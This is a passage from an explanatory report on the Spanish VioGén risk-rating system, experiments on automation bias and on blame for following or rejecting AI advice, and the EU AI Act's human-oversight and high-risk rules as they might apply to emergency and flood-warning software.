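| Low | 41.82% | 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| No appreciable risk (abolished in 2025) | 45.30% | 90 days under the 2019 rules |

After a complaint, women at medium risk or above get their first follow-up within 15 days, sooner than women at lower risk. A full new assessment is required if there is a new complaint or the man breaches a court order.

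### Officers may raise the level but not lower it

The ministry's protocol makes the officer responsible for the final decision, whether or not they agree with the software. But the officer may only raise the risk level, and only when evidence that the form does not cover makes this necessary to protect the woman. The rule makes sense because a rating that is too low may lead to a death, while one that is too high wastes police time. When a rating is too low, the officer can therefore be at fault only for wrong answers on the form or for failing to raise the level.

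An officer who raises a woman's risk level commits colleagues to more work, because the protection measures for each level are compulsory. Women at the lower levels mainly get follow-up calls, while extreme cases get round-the-clock surveillance. One police union says that in some places a single officer is assigned more than 100 victims. An officer who cannot supply the required measures must tell whoever controls staffing and record the problem in VioGén. That record could show a court who knew about the shortage and when.

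Both Eticas and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) took the 95 percent figure from a study published in 2014, before the ministry revised the protocol in 2016, 2019 and 2025. Officials gave the same figure to The New York Times for an investigation reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), but the article does not give the years the figure covers.

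### Deaths after a low rating

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police outside Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her at low risk, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day. A few days later she won a restraining order, which her family says he largely ignored. He killed her seven weeks after the beating. Her neighbours told a newspaper that police had never interviewed them.

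Since 2007, current or former partners had killed 990 women in Spain, according to the ministry, and VioGén had assessed 247 of them. The ministry would not release those ratings, so the newspaper used a judicial agency's reports on 98 of the women. VioGén had rated 55 of the 98 at low or negligible risk.

Women rated below medium risk made up 56 percent of the deaths but about 83 percent of active cases in 2024. If the ratings had carried no information, the two shares should have been about equal. On these figures, women rated at medium risk or above were killed at about four times the rate of the others, even though they received more protection. The comparison is rough because the deaths and the active cases come from different years. Most of the women killed were in the lower-rated group because that group is much larger. Police could not have protected them simply by distrusting every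 low rating, because that would have meant stronger measures for about 76,000 women.

### The ministry's defence

The ministry told the newspaper that homicide is hard to predict because it is so rare. The 247 women killed were about 0.03 percent of the 814,000 who had reported violence. The ministry also said that some women died more than a year after their first assessment and that others were killed by a different partner.

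Its point about rarity is sound. Since 2019 VioGén has also run a separate scale for the risk of homicide. According to Eticas, the scale's developers found that it correctly cleared 60 percent of cases that did not end in a killing. If that held for all women in the system, the scale would flag about 4,000 of every 10,000 women, of whom at most three would be killed.

The ministry also said that repeat attacks had fallen from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent since 2007, and called VioGén's contribution to reducing violence an "incontestable fact". This is weaker evidence, because courts, shelters and social services also changed over those years, and the count omits unreported attacks. For legal and ethical reasons, nobody can leave a comparison group of women without protection to measure how much the software helps. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has studied VioGén, told the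 newspaper that its effectiveness remained unclear.

According to the ministry's figures, about 14 percent of women rated at low risk reported being harmed again, as did 8 percent of those rated at negligible risk. The software does separate the two groups, but the label "negligible" understates a risk of about one in twelve.

A 2017 study by the ministry's own team tested how well VioGén ranks cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports the results as areas under the curve of 0.658 to 0.8. This measure is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman who is attacked again than to one who is not. VioGén does better than the 0.5 expected from chance, but even at 0.8 it puts one such pair in five in the wrong order.

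### What outside auditors could examine

Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential audit. Officials welcomed the offer but never allowed the audit, so the foundation worked from public records of killings and from interviews with 31 women whose cases had gone through VioGén.

More than 80 percent of the women described problems with the questionnaire. One had an anxiety attack while answering and went to hospital. Another waited 12 hours for a change of shift because the first officer had called her a liar. About 35 percent had not learned their risk level. Eticas found the women through a survivors' network, so these percentages don't apply to everyone who reports violence. The interviews show how wrong answers get into the form. A frightened or exhausted woman leaves something out and the officer ticks "no", so the score is wrong even though the software adds up the answers correctly.

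Eticas also pointed to a 2015 Spanish law that provides for audits of fully automated decisions by public bodies. VioGén falls outside this law because an officer confirms each result. The foundation argued that the system should not be exempt from independent audit when officers change so few results. Its case for an audit is good even if officers review the scores carefully, because they cannot check the weights or the cut-offs.

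### The state pays for a death near Seville

In September 2016 a young mother near Seville reported her husband to the Civil Guard, a national police force, and asked for a protection order. VioGén rated her at no appreciable risk, and a judge refused the order. Her husband killed her 29 days after the complaint. The judgment uses other names, but the dates, place and rating match the case of Stefany González Escarraman, aged 26, whose family won a verdict against the state in 2020.

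In the commentary *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*, Supreme Court judge Magro Servet (2021) describes how the Audiencia Nacional, a national court that hears claims against ministries, treated each party.

| Party | Part in the death | Outcome in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | Direct cause | Criminal liability, separate from this claim |
| Judge who refused the order | Indirect cause | Outside the claim, because judicial error has its own procedure |
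| Civil Guard officers | Did not recognise a risk they could have seen | The ministry answered for them |
| VioGén | Gave the lowest rating on the officers' answers | No separate finding |
| Interior ministry | Responsible for the police service | Paid €180,000 |

The Council of State, which advises the government, had recommended rejecting the claim. The court preferred a dissenting opinion from the council that listed what the officers had overlooked. A medical report recorded a bruised eye and scratches on the woman's neck, while her husband had no injuries. His mother had seen the assault, but the opinion found no sign that officers had looked for witnesses. Five days after the complaint, her husband burst into her interview at the town's equality office, where staff saw her shake so badly she could hardly speak. The office was in contact with the Civil Guard six days before she died,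 but the risk rating stayed the same.

Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, describes the ruling as compensation for a "calculation error", but the court's reasons point to a poor investigation. Settling the question would require knowing which boxes the officers ticked. The court accepted that the officers had carried out the assessment, but according to the dissenting opinion there was no trace of the completed forms. The court could leave the question open because the ministry was responsible for both the Civil Guard and the software. If a private firm had supplied VioGén, a missing form would have made it much harder to divide the damages.

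The family had less to prove than the prosecutors in the Valencia flood case. The court accepted that a higher rating might not have saved the woman, but held the state liable because the police had failed to recognise a risk when doing so might have prevented the murder. It awarded less than half of the €375,739 the family had claimed, partly because the state had caused the death only indirectly and the judge's refusal had contributed. In this kind of claim the state pays and no individual officer is convicted.

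Molina Sánchez (2026), in *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa*, proposes a clearer way to set compensation. A family would receive a share of full damages equal to the probability that proper protection would have prevented the harm. If that probability were 40 percent, the state would pay 40 percent of full damages. Below 10 percent it would pay nothing, and above 75 percent it would pay the full sum. Spanish courts already use this "lost chance" approach in medical cases. Molina Sánchez would base the probability on studies of VioGén, which take the details of each woman's case into account. But if officers gave the software wrong answers, as a family may claim, its estimate for that woman would be wrong too. The ministry would also hold most of the data that a court would use against it.

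### What the 2025 revision changed

The ministry announced a new protocol in January 2025 after questions about the system's effectiveness, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). It took effect on 30 June 2025. The ministry abolished the rating "no appreciable risk" and conceded that some women who had received it later suffered serious attacks. Officers must now tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, which responds to a complaint from the Eticas interviews. Some high-risk cases also go through a period of supervision before police can close them.

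The new deadlines would have helped Hemid more than Escarraman. Hemid had a restraining order, so police would now have to reassess her within 15 days. Escarraman had none, and police may take up to 90 days to reassess a woman who is rated at low risk and has no court order. Escarraman's husband killed her on day 29. New information can trigger an earlier assessment, but in her case the police already had new information and did not act on it.

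The ministry kept the rule that officers can only raise a level. It also told them that the software's accuracy depends closely on the quality of the data they enter. That is true, but it makes officers the obvious people to blame for a low rating, even though the ministry chose the weights, the cut-offs and the number of police. In November 2025 Aina Calvo, the secretary of state for security, was more willing to share the blame. She said that each case reflects an institutional failure, but that "thousands of lives have been saved", according to The Leader's *Aina Calvo warns of three major risks threatening progress against gender-based violence* (2025).

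### Why 95 percent agreement does not prove automation bias

Suppose that a share *e* of the software's ratings are too low. Officers raise a share *c* of these and needlessly raise a share *f* of the others. The share they leave unchanged is

$$1-ec-(1-e)f$$

Very different officers can produce the same 95 percent:

| Ratings that are too low (*e*) | Of these, raised by officers (*c*) | Other ratings raised (*f*) | Left unchanged |
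|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 95% |
| 25% | 20% | 0% | 95% |
| Any share | 5% | 5% | 95% |

The officers in the top row catch every mistake, while those in the bottom row raise ratings no more accurately than chance. The rule against lowering a rating also inflates agreement, since an officer who thinks a rating is too high has to leave it unchanged.

The officer also supplies the answers that the software uses to compute the rating. An officer who does not believe a woman may tick "no" for threats she described, and the software then returns a low rating that matches what the officer already thought. In that case, the officer and the software agree because of the officer's own mistake. Escarraman's case could be an example of this or of automation bias. Officers may have discounted evidence of danger before they filled in the form, or they may have trusted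 the rating over that evidence.

To show automation bias, researchers need cases in which they know the software is wrong. A later attack does not prove that a low rating was wrong, because if 14 percent of women at low risk are attacked again, some attacks will follow ratings that were reasonable on the evidence. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the cases themselves.

### Experiments with wrong advice

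In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft while watching gauges. Some also had a computer aid that told them when to respond. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65 percent of cases, although they knew the gauges were always right.

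A year later, the same researchers found that students made fewer such errors if they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Working in pairs did not help, and a warning about automation bias reduced wrong actions but not missed events. This suggests that requiring a second signature on a VioGén form would prevent fewer errors than making officers explain how they had checked the evidence.

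In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in which people in the Netherlands decided on teachers' contracts. Participants received a prediction, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The studies had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and those in the last study were civil servants.

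The two sets of results are compatible because Skitka and her colleagues compared people who had advice with people who had none, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared two sources of the same advice. People may follow poor advice from a colleague just as readily as from a computer. If so, replacing VioGén with an experienced officer's written opinion would not by itself make the officer reviewing it more critical.

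Participants in their second study were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person's group. The pattern did not appear among the civil servants, whom the researchers surveyed soon after a Dutch scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits. Police might likewise accept a low rating more easily for a woman they are already inclined to doubt. One migrant woman told Eticas that officers had refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. Police in another city accepted the complaint, and VioGén rated her at high risk.

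In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive ChatGPT's advice on six written cases, either unaltered or with deliberate errors in three. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, but those who saw the errors still scored lower on diagnosis, at 73 percent compared with 85 percent for the others. The gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment.

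Eticas reported a claim that Spanish officers relied more on VioGén when the pandemic increased their workload. A pathology experiment gives that claim only partial support. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved the experts' results overall, but 7 percent of the time they abandoned a correct estimate for wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the errors worse. With only 28 participants, the study is weak evidence either way.

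*Bias in the Loop*, the largest of the three studies, is the most relevant to the form. Beck and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 people checking AI suggestions, and those who had to correct each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A Spanish officer who raises a risk level commits colleagues to patrols as well as paperwork, so the temptation to keep the computed level is probably stronger.

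None of these participants were police officers assessing a real woman's safety, so the experiments cannot show how many of VioGén's low ratings officers accept wrongly. The ministry could find out by giving two groups of officers the same written cases, for which specialists had already agreed on the right risk level. One group would see a computed rating that was deliberately too low, and the other would see no rating. The difference in how often each group chose too low a level would measure the bias. Police could also mix such test cases into ordinary work, provided they removed them before anyone sent out a patrol.

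## Experiments on who is blamed after following or rejecting AI advice

A reviewer who disagrees with software has to consider what will happen if the software is right. Researchers have studied who gets blamed by giving people a short written case in which someone is harmed, and varying whether the professional involved followed the AI's advice. Most of these cases concern doctors, because juries can decide American malpractice trials and ordinary people can act as jurors in an online survey.

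### An unusual dose of a cancer drug

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer surveyed about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend doses of chemotherapy. Depending on the version, the system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher score means less risk of liability.

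Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 for *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). They added German participants, including hospital doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the judge.

| AI recommended | Doctor | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German doctors (248) |
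|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The journal prints one of the German doctors' scores as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

The doctor who rejected standard advice came last in all four groups. In the 2020 rows, accepting the AI's advice added an average of 1.2 points and giving the standard dose added 0.7. Because the patient was always harmed, each doctor had either followed a bad recommendation or overruled a good one, and participants were more forgiving of the first mistake.

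By 2023 the advantage of accepting had shrunk to 0.4 points among Americans, and among German adults it was 0.2. The direction of this advantage is therefore much better established than its size. A lower score also does not necessarily mean a lost lawsuit, since only one of the 16 averages is below the midpoint of the scale.

In a flood, the written emergency plan is the equivalent of standard care. An official who rejects a recommendation that the plan also supports would be most open to blame. If the software recommends evacuating a town because of a ravine that the town's plan doesn't mention, accepting and rejecting the advice may look about equally reasonable.

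### Radiologists who missed what the software found

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested a more direct disagreement, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases about a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. In one, the radiologist overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

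| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist benefited only a little when the AI had made the same mistake, but when the AI had found the bleed, the share of people siding with the patient rose by almost 20 points. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic that "gets everything perfect", and says they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes errors. That supports the defence a Copenhagen dispatcher could offer, that about four in five alerts were false.

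The same research group then varied how the radiologist read the scan. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, published in March 2026, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75 percent found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had looked once before seeing the flag and again afterwards. With about 140 people in each group, the margin of error on this 22-point gap is roughly 11 points either way, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. AJMC (2026), a trade journal on managed care, notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would also help when the AI misses the problem.

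The second look did not help the patient, because the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Jurors gave credit for visibly being careful, which an official responding to a flash flood may not have time to do.

### When approval is the safe choice

Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, told Penn State that these judgments push radiologists not to disagree with AI, which causes patients anxiety and unnecessary tests.

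Suppose an official cares only about personal consequences. Approving a wrong recommendation costs the official *a* in blame, rejecting a right one costs *b*, and *p* is the chance that the recommendation is right. The official approves when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If approving a wrong recommendation and rejecting a correct one are equally bad, the official approves only recommendations that are more likely right than wrong. If rejecting a correct one is three times as bad, the official approves any recommendation with more than a 25 percent chance of being right.

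This bias does not always harm the public. In the earlier invented example, a missed flood did twenty times as much harm as a false alarm, so the public would want even an unchecked warning if it had more than about a 5 percent chance of being right. An official who feared blame for wrongly rejecting a warning three times as much as blame for wrongly approving one would still warn too rarely.

The incentive to follow the software's advice does more damage when the software recommends doing nothing. If a Spanish police officer leaves a low VioGén risk rating unchanged to avoid blame, the woman gets little more than follow-up calls.

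Jurors in the radiology studies never judged a radiologist who had trusted a false AI flag and sent a healthy patient for treatment. The chemotherapy experiments did include harm from following bad advice, and the difference they found was modest.

### Judges, government offices and human advisers

There is less evidence on public officials, and it points in a different direction. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested whether people punish officials for departing from an algorithm, which would make officials rely on it too much. They ran two experiments about judges on three representative American samples and found no support for the effect they had hypothesised.

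This is the closest evidence for an emergency manager, and it is a reason not to apply the radiologists' figures to one directly. The public may see judges and radiologists differently, because people expect judges to use their own judgment, whereas a bleed is either on the scan or not. A flood official's decision involves both, since the water level is a fact and the choice to evacuate a town is a judgment.

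*The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information on citizens' blame* reports a survey experiment in which 1,098 citizens in China blamed government less for an administrative error when AI had made the decision or helped to make it. Caution about criticising the government might lower everyone's answers, but it should not explain the gap by itself, because the researchers compared versions of the same case. Participants assigned more blame when they had information about how deserving the victims were. News coverage of a flood gives the public a lot of this information.

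Officials took advice from people long before they had software, so a human expert may be the fairer comparison for an AI adviser. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked participants to judge people who had followed advice to act selfishly or generously, and to divide responsibility between the adviser and the person who acted. Participants assigned slightly more responsibility to human advisers than to AI advisers, a difference of about two points when answers typically varied by 25. An official who follows a hydrologist's advice would apparently shift about as much responsibility as one who follows an AI's.

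### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a person in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure over which they had little control, protecting the technology as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Her examples come from industry and aviation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed human error.

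Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The plane's design made recovery harder. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and the stall warning went silent when the wings' angle to the airflow became extreme. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and mentioned Airbus's known problem with the tubes further down.

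Flight 447 has since become a test of Elish's idea. A Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023, though the ruling acknowledged civil liability (Bir, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*, 2026). In May 2026 an appeal court convicted both companies and called them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted (AFP, *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash*, 2026). The companies had blamed the crew throughout. Each received the maximum fine of €225,000, together less than €2,000 for each person killed, and both said they would appeal (Associated Press, *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty*, 2026).

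The conviction shows that blame can move, though it does not refute Elish, who was writing about public perceptions and not legal liability. She expected the effect to be strongest soon after a publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press learned of those accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. For Flight 447, the blame took 17 years to shift.

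Who pays damages is separate from who takes the blame. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with the victim's family and prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Institutions usually pay damages, as the Spanish state did after the killing near Seville, because they have the money and the law lets victims claim from them. In a criminal case, prosecutors need someone to charge, and Spanish law does not allow them to charge the state.

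The crumple zone concept also fits some reviewers better than others. A police officer who cannot see VioGén's weights and is not allowed to lower its rating has the limited control that Elish describes. The minister under investigation in Valencia had the legal power to order an alert, so on the judge's account the concept does not fit her, whatever part her advisers played.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 American mock jurors divided the fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the organisation that deployed the system and the AI. The accidents included a data loss and a leaked manuscript. A third of the participants gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked for a new division. The AI's share often went to the user and the victim.

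The user's larger share of the blame fits the crumple zone idea, but the victim's does not. In many American states, a victim who bears about half the fault or more receives no damages, so a few extra percentage points can eliminate the award. In a flood case, jurors told that they cannot blame the forecasting model might similarly start asking why the dead man went to fetch his car.

### Harm by doing nothing

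People tend to judge harm more severely when someone causes it by acting than by failing to act. *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) describes a tennis player who wants his rival to fall ill before a match. In one version, he recommends a dish that he knows will make the rival sick. In another, the rival orders it himself and the player says nothing. The intention and the result are the same, but many participants judged the player less harshly when he stayed silent.

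*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples and found a moderate average difference of about 0.45 standard deviations between responses to action and inaction. The estimate was imprecise, and there were signs that journals had published stronger results more readily. The difference also appeared to depend on whether the person had a responsible role.

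That qualification matters for emergencies because an official in charge of alerts has a duty to act, much as a guarantor does in Spanish criminal law. The radiologists also had a duty to act, and nearly three-quarters of the jurors found against the radiologist for failing to report a bleed that the AI had pointed out. A tennis player has less of a duty to a rival than a doctor has to a patient, so the classic tennis experiment probably overstates the leniency an official could expect.

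A record of the choice may affect blame as much as the duty does. In *The Omission Effect in Moral Cognition* (2011), DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban described a bystander who could save a person from death. In one version, he pressed a button that had no effect except to show that he had chosen not to help, instead of letting time run out. Participants judged him as harshly as someone who had caused the death directly. Approval software creates that kind of evidence when it records that an official clicked "postpone".

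### From a page of text to a courtroom

Real jurors spend days on a case, hear experts from both sides and argue with one another, whereas participants in these experiments read alone for a few minutes. Many did not read carefully. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished their survey for failing comprehension checks, although the result was the same with everyone included. Tacconelli and colleagues analysed just over half of the American adults who took part.

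The written cases also specify whether the decision caused the harm, which prosecutors in Valencia would have to prove for every victim. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the treatment had caused the harm and asked only whether the doctor had been reasonable. People may judge differently when hundreds have died than when one doctor has harmed one patient. Many American claims over late warnings never reach a jury because of official immunity. Auditors and parliamentary committees ask different questions and have time to read the logs.

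Real cases about AI advice are only beginning to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The review warns that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. It supports asking doctors to record a reason for their choice other than the software's recommendation. That record would help an honest reviewer in court, and the experiment with two readings suggests that jurors might give credit for it.

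### An experiment on postponement

In the experiments by Tobia and colleagues and by the German-American team, the doctor could only accept or reject the AI's advice, and the radiologists had already reached a conclusion. These designs cannot show how people judge an official who has not yet decided, which is the usual situation when an alert is late.

A test would need to keep the harm constant and vary how the official failed to act in time. Suppose software correctly recommends at 18:00 that residents go upstairs, and floodwater arrives at 19:00 and kills twelve people. In one version, the official rejects the recommendation at 18:05. In another, the official waits for a new forecast and approves the recommendation at 19:10. In a third, the official never opens the message. In each version, half of the participants would also see a log of what the official did and when.

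Participants would say whether the official breached a duty, whether the official should lose the job, and how to divide the fault among the official, the agency, the software company and the residents. To reliably detect a difference between 50 and 60 percent, the researchers would need about 385 people in each of the six groups, or some 2,300 in all. Some participants should discuss the case in groups of twelve before answering, as a jury would.

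If participants put much less blame on the official who waited than on the one who rejected the recommendation, officials would have a personal reason to postpone even when delay is as deadly as refusal. The groups with the log would show whether keeping a record removes that reason. A further version, in which the recommendation is wrong and someone dies in a needless evacuation, would measure the blame for approving a false alarm, which the radiology studies did not measure.

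## Laws that require human oversight of AI

The main oversight rules in the EU, Britain and the United States require organisations to have a person who can question or stop the software, but none of them limits how long that person may take to approve a recommendation. If people blame an official less for waiting than for refusing, lawmakers could correct the incentive to wait by making delay a breach.

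The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act of 2024 and apply to AI systems that the Act classifies as "high-risk". The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. When an ambulance service buys dispatch software, the seller is the provider and the ambulance service is the deployer. The dispatcher who reads the recommendation is neither, so a dispatcher who acts slowly does not personally breach the Act.

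### Article 14: five abilities and no time limit

Article 14 mainly binds the provider. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to do five things:

| The overseer must be able to | Example in a dispatch centre | Does it help a reviewer who is too slow? |
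|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice faults | Know that the software handles some languages badly | Yes, because less remains to check |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Keep questioning the caller after a low score | No, it encourages more checking |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know how often an "urgent" label is wrong | Yes, because a known error rate shortens the decision |
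| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Send the ambulance to another patient | No |
| Stop the system safely | Go back to a manual queue | No, the manual queue may be slower |

The article mentions automation bias but not under-response, which is the error clinicians made when they dismissed correct sepsis alerts. Training based only on the article's wording might make those clinicians even more doubtful of alerts.

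A lawyer could still argue that Article 14 covers delay. The article is meant to minimise risks to health and safety, and oversight measures must suit the system's "context of use". If a dispatcher needs four minutes to find out why the software rated a call as urgent, the provider will struggle to show that oversight is effective in an emergency. No court has tested this argument, because the article does not yet apply to anyone.

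Lawmakers specified the procedure for one use of software, identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control where it would be disproportionate. Lawmakers did not set a time limit for emergency dispatch.

### Article 26: competent people with authority

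Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's summary, also lists duties to monitor the system and to suspend its use if a risk appears.

Authority is the requirement most relevant to delay. In Kerr County, the dispatcher who heard the firefighter's request could not send the alert without a supervisor. A European agency that assigned someone in that position to oversee a high-risk system would have trouble showing that the person had the necessary authority. The support requirement may help an overseer who has too many alerts to review, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An agency with one overworked reviewer on the night shift could cite that freedom in its defence.

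A provider's instructions could still set a deadline for human review. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* requires deployers to take measures to use a system according to those instructions. If the instructions told agencies to review every alert within two minutes, an agency that routinely took ten would risk breaching the Act. Providers don't have to include such a limit, but a provider worried about blame for late decisions has a reason to.

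The Act's deadlines apply only after harm has occurred. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and the provider must normally report it to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to serious harm. If the software gave the right advice on time and an official left it unread, the provider would probably say its system had no incident to report.

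Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The Valencia judge was still asking for recordings two years after the flood, so an agency that deletes its logs after six months could lose the evidence of a delay long before an investigator asks for it.

Public bodies must also register their use of a high-risk system, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Before they first use it, they must assess its effect on fundamental rights, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* notes. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system. Agencies could use it to estimate how long approval will take on a busy night, but the Act does not require this.

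Breaking the Article 14 requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Agent Liability EU, a website on AI compliance. Each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies, so an emergency service may face no fine.

### Are flood and evacuation warnings high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(d), which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, or triages emergency patients. It doesn't mention floods, warnings or evacuations.

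In May 2026 the European Commission published a draft interpretation, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The table draws on examples from it.

| What the software does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Sorts calls to 112 by urgency and routes responders | High-risk |
| Listens to a call and points out signs of a life-threatening emergency, as in Copenhagen | High-risk |
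| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Interprets flood or fire risk before an emergency to help set priorities, with a commander confirming | Exempt, because the task is preparatory |
| Identifies areas likely to flood or models the spread of a fire | Outside point 5(d) |

The draft test for forecasting software is whether its specific purpose is to decide when or where to dispatch emergency services. A program that recommends which streets to evacuate does not meet the test if its output goes only to a mayor, who then tells residents to leave. It would meet the test if it also recommended where to send rescue boats. On this reading, the Act's oversight rules would not cover a system like PGTEC, the flood model of the Poyo ravine, even if it also recommended sending the phone alert.

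A system might also count as high-risk under point 2 of the annex, which covers AI that works as a safety component in road traffic and in supplies such as water and electricity. One system that the draft guidelines treat as high-risk links water levels to the management of locks for road traffic. But the software must directly protect the infrastructure, and the state must have officially identified the operator as critical. A flood siren protects people in their homes, so it would seldom qualify.

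It seems odd that software that chooses which of two patients gets an ambulance is high-risk, while software that recommends evacuating a town is not. The Commission could fairly defend leaving out general forecasts, because they inform everyone without deciding anything about any individual, and extra obligations could slow down the weather services that produce them. That defence is much weaker for a program that recommends a specific evacuation, because the agency using it would have no duty under Article 26 to choose a competent reviewer, give that person authority or keep the logs.

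The Commission also says in the draft that human involvement does not affect whether a listed use counts as high-risk, and that a provider cannot avoid that classification by adding an approval step. But in its example of an exempt system, the commander's confirmation helps to show that the software's work is only preparatory. The exemption therefore relies partly on the commander's check, but it also removes the provider's duty under Article 14 to make sure that the commander can understand and question the system.

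The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. A sentence on evacuation recommendations in the final version would settle the Commission's position.

According to the European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, VioGén belongs to a high-risk category. But the AI Act covers only AI, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Spain's interior ministry could argue that this exclusion applies to VioGén because it adds up fixed weights.

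### Rules that start in 2027 and 2028

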